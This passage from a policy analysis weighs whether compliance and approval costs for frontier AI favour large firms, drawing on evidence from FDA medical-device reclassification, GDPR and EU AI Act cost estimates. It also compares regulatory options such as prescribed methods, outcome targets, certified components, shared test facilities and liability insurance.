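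The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was. Approval times for later devices fell by about 40% after the FDA published formal guidance on what applications should contain and how it would evaluate them. Uncertainty about the procedure seems to have mattered more than the difficulty of the technology. However, the FDA is more likely to publish guidance once it understands a type of device, so the guidance may not have caused the whole fall.

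Small firms were less likely to make first devices. The share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among makers of first devices than among makers of later ones. A large company can live on income from its other products during a seven-month delay, while a start-up may run out of money. A cost that falls on new designs can therefore also protect large firms.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studies what happened when the FDA moved whole types of medical device into a less strictly regulated class. Class III devices generally need approval based on clinical evidence, which cost firms $75 million on average in a 2010 survey of mostly early-stage companies. Class II devices usually go through the 510(k) route, which cost an average of $24 million. Makers of Class I devices generally only have to register their facilities.

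Rogers compared the reclassified device types with similar types that stayed in their class or changed class later. The two groups had followed similar trends before the change, and firms could rarely predict when the FDA would act, so the change of class probably caused the differences that followed.

| Effect per device type | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Entry by new firms | Up 600% in FDA submissions | Up 72% in patent data |
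| Patents | More than doubled | Up by about 60%, but less certain |
| Prices of procedures using the devices | Little change | Down 32% |
| Serious harm to patients | No consistent change | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |

The 600% increase started from a very low base, with entry rising from about one new firm per decade for each device type to about seven. The estimated price fall was also less than half as large when devices were matched to procedures in a different way.

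After device types moved from Class III to Class II, the firms with the least experience of FDA review increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. This is strong evidence that approval costs had protected experienced firms. But established device makers also entered device types that were new to them about five times as often, so the old rules had been discouraging new products at those firms too.

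Rogers attributes the surprising fall in hospitalisations mainly to liability. Makers of Class II devices could argue in court that they had complied with the FDA's requirements, but they lost this defence when their devices moved to Class I. Safety improved most at larger firms, which had more to lose in a lawsuit. Safety did not detectably change after a 2015 reclassification in which the makers had no such defence to lose.

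The safety results are less certain than the results on entry. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Fiedler described the safety results for the move from Class III to Class II as mixed and somewhat noisy, and Rogers' preferred comparison suggests that hospitalisations may have risen.

The FDA also chose device types whose risks it understood fairly well. Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II makes it no less safe once the type has been in use for about 30 years, or 63 years for a move to Class I. Frontier models are much newer. The study is therefore good evidence that approval costs keep small firms out, but poor evidence that regulators could safely stop requiring approval for frontier AI.

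### Did Europe's privacy law help large firms?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires firms to document how they handle personal data and to be able to demonstrate that they comply. This imposes costs similar to those of assurance, although the GDPR does not require approval before sale.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the law took effect, websites cut their use of suppliers for EU visitors by 15%, and they were more likely to drop small ones. Concentration among suppliers, measured as the sum of their squared market shares, rose by 17%. Most of the rise came from suppliers owned by Google and Facebook. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching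 most closely.

Even if the small suppliers could afford to comply, they may have lost business because websites, which could face penalties themselves, preferred suppliers they thought were safer. Similarly, a hospital that would be liable for a chatbot's mistakes might choose a famous developer over an unknown one with equally good evidence.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) led about a third of the apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. Losing apps that few people use does little harm, but some of the missing new apps might have become popular.

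These studies suggest that compliance costs can quickly benefit large firms, though the benefit may not last. They are a weaker guide to frontier AI, which has only a few developers and costs much more to enter than the app market.

### Where do the €400,000 and 17% estimates come from?

People who argue that the EU AI Act protects large firms often cite estimates that it costs a small firm up to €400,000 and adds 17% to the cost of an AI system. Both figures come from research that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, carried out with two consultancies in late 2020, before the Commission published its proposal.

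The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) estimates the cost of compliance for a hypothetical "AI unit" that costs €170,000 to develop. It lists the tasks needed to meet each requirement, estimates the time for each, and prices most of the work at €32 an hour. Work on training data, for example, takes about 86 hours and costs €2,763. Human oversight costs €7,764, mostly for a tenth of a data scientist's time. DataGuidance, a legal information service, puts the total for all five requirements at about €30,000 a year, or roughly 17% of the cost of the unit.

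The study assumes that compliance costs rise in proportion to development costs. A system that costs €340,000 counts as two units, so its compliance cost is twice that of a one-unit system. Under this assumption, large and small firms pay the same percentage of their development costs, so the 17% estimate cannot show that the Act favours large firms.

Mueller, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the study to produce the much-quoted total in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply by the researchers who did the study, says the total probably came from applying 17% to all investment in AI. The main requirements cover only high-risk systems, which the study assumed would make up 10% of all AI systems. That alone would reduce €31 billion to about €3 billion.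 The full 17% also applies only to firms that were doing none of the required work already.

Mueller also claimed that a firm with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits. CEPS thought he had probably added the €71,400 annual cost of maintaining a quality management system to the cost of setting one up, which it had estimated at €193,000 to €330,000, using the top of that range. Such a system is a set of written procedures for tasks like testing products and handling complaints. Only firms without one would have to pay the setup cost, and they could use the same system for later products.

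Unlike the 17%, this cost is mostly fixed, so it can protect large firms. Setting up the system and maintaining it for the first year would cost Mueller's firm 4% of its turnover, but a firm with a turnover of €1 billion only 0.04%. If the small firm spread the set-up cost over five years, it would pay about 1.4% of turnover a year, which is a real disadvantage but much less than 40% of profits every year.

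ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff left quality management systems out of their own assessment on the grounds that most companies making AI systems already had them. The Commission likewise said that firms need accuracy anyway to sell their products. Mueller told Tech Monitor that if companies already met such requirements, the law was unnecessary. A spokesperson answered that fundamental rights and safety could not depend on companies' goodwill.

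These are forecasts based on estimated hours and prices, made before anyone had measured what firms spent. They cover systems for high-risk uses, such as assessing students, and not frontier models. Both estimates are still in use, and Marino and Lane (2026) cite them in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* as evidence that compliance will be expensive.

### Is compliance or computing the larger barrier?

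The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is more relevant to frontier AI because it covers general-purpose models. The table adds up its estimates for evaluations, documentation and quality management:

| Model | Total investment | Compliance cost | Compliance as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ training operations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| GPT-4 | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
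| 10²⁶ training operations | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Investment rises about 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but compliance costs rise only 1.7-fold. Compliance is therefore close to a fixed cost, and as a share of investment it is about 19 times as high for the smallest model as for the largest. Even so, the AI chips for the smallest model cost about €13 million, 16 times as much as compliance. Chips for the largest cost €1.36 billion, more than 900 times as much as compliance.

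The Future Society favours stricter rules, and some of its assumptions make compliance look cheap. It counts the full price of buying chips as investment, although a developer could rent them. But about €41 million of the investment in the smallest model is labour, so compliance would add only about 2% even if computing were free. Other assumptions make compliance look more expensive, because the estimates use San Francisco salaries and an early version of the rules that was stricter than the alternatives then under discussion.

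The leading frontier developers each earn well over $10 billion a year, so even the hypothetical $50 million assurance cost would take less than 0.5% of their revenue. A new competitor would find $50 million harder to pay, but would need far more than that for chips. Under current rules, computing costs are a larger barrier to building a frontier model than assurance costs. Computing costs can also protect established designs, because a developer may have to pay for a large training run to learn whether an unusual architecture works at scale.

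Compulsory approval could change this by adding delay. If investors want a 10% annual return, leaving a €457 million investment idle for six months costs about €23 million, or 22 times the compliance cost of GPT-4 in the table. A new developer with only one model would have nothing to sell during the wait, unlike an established developer, which could keep selling its previous model.

### Can assurance help new firms?

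Lawmakers can exempt small developers. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, American bills often cover developers based on the amount of computing they use, its cost, or the firm's revenue. California exempts developers with revenue below $500 million from some duties, but they must still publish a report on each new model, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

Exempting small firms helps them only until they outgrow the exemption. Suppose crossing the threshold adds $10 million a year in costs, and the firm makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue. It would need another $50 million in revenue to make up the loss, so it might slow its growth or sell itself to a larger company. Duties that increased gradually with revenue would reduce this problem. A small firm's model can also be as dangerous as a large firm's, which limits how much lawmakers can safely exempt.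 And exemptions for small firms don't encourage large firms to try new designs.

New firms can also buy parts that a supplier has already certified, as aircraft makers do with partitioned operating systems. Suppose a supplier spends $40 million on evidence for a runtime checker and sells it to 20 firms. Each firm pays $2 million plus the supplier's markup. If evidence for the rest of the product costs $10 million, an entrant pays a little over $12 million instead of $50 million. However, each firm's product has to work with the checker, so the 20 firms may end up with similar architectures.

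Marino and Lane propose making compliance cheaper with two programs, one that would continuously check whether an AI system complies with the law and another that would repair any faults. They argue that lower compliance costs would remove a barrier to entry and increase competition. Their proposal is a research plan, not a working product, and a program built to inspect familiar systems might be unable to assess a new design.

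Approval can also win customers for an unknown firm. Rogers cites Carpenter and colleagues, who argue that review builds demand and so encourages entry. Suppose a product is worth $100 to a customer if it is safe but costs the customer $400 if it is not. If customers see a 15% chance that an unknown firm's product is unsafe, they value it at 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 = $25. If approval lowers the risk they see to 2%, the value rises to $90. The firm could then charge up to $65 more, and at that price the extra revenue from about 770,000 customers would cover $50 million spent on evidence.

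In Rogers' data, the cost of approval outweighed this benefit, since entry increased when review became lighter. But doctors already knew those types of device. Trust may matter more in a new market where customers have little experience with the products.

An established firm may sincerely believe in a high standard and still gain from it. Waymo may be an example, because Axios noted that its preferred standards would reward its head start. A rule requiring hundreds of millions of miles of evidence would protect Waymo as a firm, because a new rival would need years to collect that much. Waymo also argues that cars should combine cameras, radar and lidar. A rule requiring all three would protect a design, and would exclude Tesla's camera-only system however large Tesla's fleet became. Waymo's interest doesn't make either argument wrong, but it gives regulators good reason to seek evidence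 from other sources.

### How do different rules affect firms and designs?

Regulators have several ways to reduce these effects, and most help either small firms or new designs more than the other.

| Rule | Effect on small firms | Effect on new designs | Where regulators have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed methods | Helpful if the instructions are clear | Usually harmful | Avionics, medical devices |
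| Outcome targets | Harmful if proof takes a large fleet | Helpful | Small aircraft |
| Separate approval of components | Helpful to buyers | Helpful within a part, harmful to new ways of dividing a system | Avionics, industrial controllers |
| Less testing for designs that are easier to verify | Helpful if they can build such designs | Helpful if the design is verifiable | Nuclear plants, avionics |
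| Pre-agreed updates | Helpful after the first approval | Often harmful | Medical devices |
| Shared test facilities | Helpful | Depends on the tests | British financial services |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Harmful to those with few assets | Helpful if insurers can judge the risk | Texas oil and gas |

With prescribed methods, a small firm knows what evidence to produce, which Stern's results suggest can save a lot of time. But a method written for one architecture may be impossible to apply to another, as with neural networks at DAL C. Detailed instructions can also be a burden. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counted about 35 technical standards planned for the EU AI Act and said implementing one could take 6 to 12 months. A firm that had to meet all of them and could handle five at a time would need three and a half to seven years.

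A firm can also follow a prescribed method without making its product much safer. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which an AI company meets the visible requirements but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society. This happens when customers find it hard to switch and regulators depend on evidence the company controls.

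An outcome target, such as a maximum crash rate, leaves engineers free to choose any design. But a firm with a small fleet may need decades to gather evidence that it meets the target, so a pure outcome target can favour large firms more than prescribed methods do. As a compromise, regulators can set an outcome target and publish at least one accepted way of meeting it. The FAA did something like this for small aeroplanes in 2017, when it replaced many detailed design requirements with broader objectives and let makers use industry standards it had accepted. A maker with an unusual design can propose its own method, but still has to pay to develop it.

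Regulators already let suppliers obtain separate approval for some components. The FAA has had a process for reusable software components since 2004, and plant operators can buy certified controllers. The resulting market in certified parts makes it cheaper to replace one part as long as its interface stays the same. A firm that divides the system differently loses much of that benefit and also has to test how the parts work together.

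Requiring less testing of designs that are easier to verify would directly favour those architectures. In the invented example, cutting a new design's approval cost from $50 million to $20 million would reduce the extra value it needs from $45 million to $15 million. The nuclear exemption for fully testable devices and the proof option in DO-178C both work this way, though few devices qualify for the exemption. The EU's Code of Practice for AI instead requires less evaluation of models that resemble ones already assessed, which favours familiar architectures.

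Pre-agreed updates can have the same drawback. If an agreed plan cuts the cost of updating an approved design from $5 million to $1 million, a new design has to be worth $49 million more than the updated one, instead of $45 million. Regulators could avoid this by letting plans cover some changes of architecture, with tests agreed in advance. The FDA has limited experience with pre-agreed plans, because makers have included them for only a small share of AI devices.

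Small firms can share test facilities instead of each building their own. If a test centre costs $30 million, ten users could pay $3 million each. Intellera's *An analysis of the cost of compliance with the AI Act* (2022) includes a scenario in which small firms save money by using the EU's network of innovation hubs, but these savings are only estimated.

Britain's financial regulator has tried a related idea, a "sandbox" in which firms test products on real customers under supervision. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found that firms accepted into it raised about 15% more capital afterwards than similar firms that were not. This supports the argument that a regulator's attention can help unknown firms win trust. The finding doesn't show that the accepted firms' products were safer, and the regulator may have picked firms that were already more promising.

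Liability leaves the choice of design to the developer, but it has less effect on a firm with few assets. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. A firm with $200 million in assets can't lose more than those assets, so its expected loss is $200,000 a year, and it has little reason to spend millions on safety.

Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry insurance, so that insurers have a reason to check their safety. In the example, a fair premium would be at least $10 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a firm earning $100 million and 0.1% for one earning $10 billion, so insurance can protect large firms much as a fixed approval cost does. Insurers may also charge more for a new design simply because they have no claims data for it.

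Texas applied this kind of rule to its oil and gas producers, requiring them to post bonds or other financial security against environmental damage. Boomhower (2019) found that the requirement quickly pushed about 6% of producers out of the market. Most of them were small, and they tended to have poor environmental records. Environmental damage then fell sharply. A rule that drives out small firms has therefore not necessarily failed, because some of them may have survived only by leaving others to pay for the harm they caused.

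Burnat and Davidson's model suggests that a rule making it easier for customers to switch developers could make products safer and help new firms. In their worked example, the chance of harm is 37% when switching is hard and there are no independent audits. It falls to 27% when switching is easy, because customers monitor the product more closely when they can act on what they find. It falls to zero if regulators also have strong audit rights. These numbers are illustrative, and no regulator has tested the combination on frontier AI. But a hospital that could move its records and software to another developer within a week could more easily leave an unsafe supplier and would be more willing to try an unknown one.
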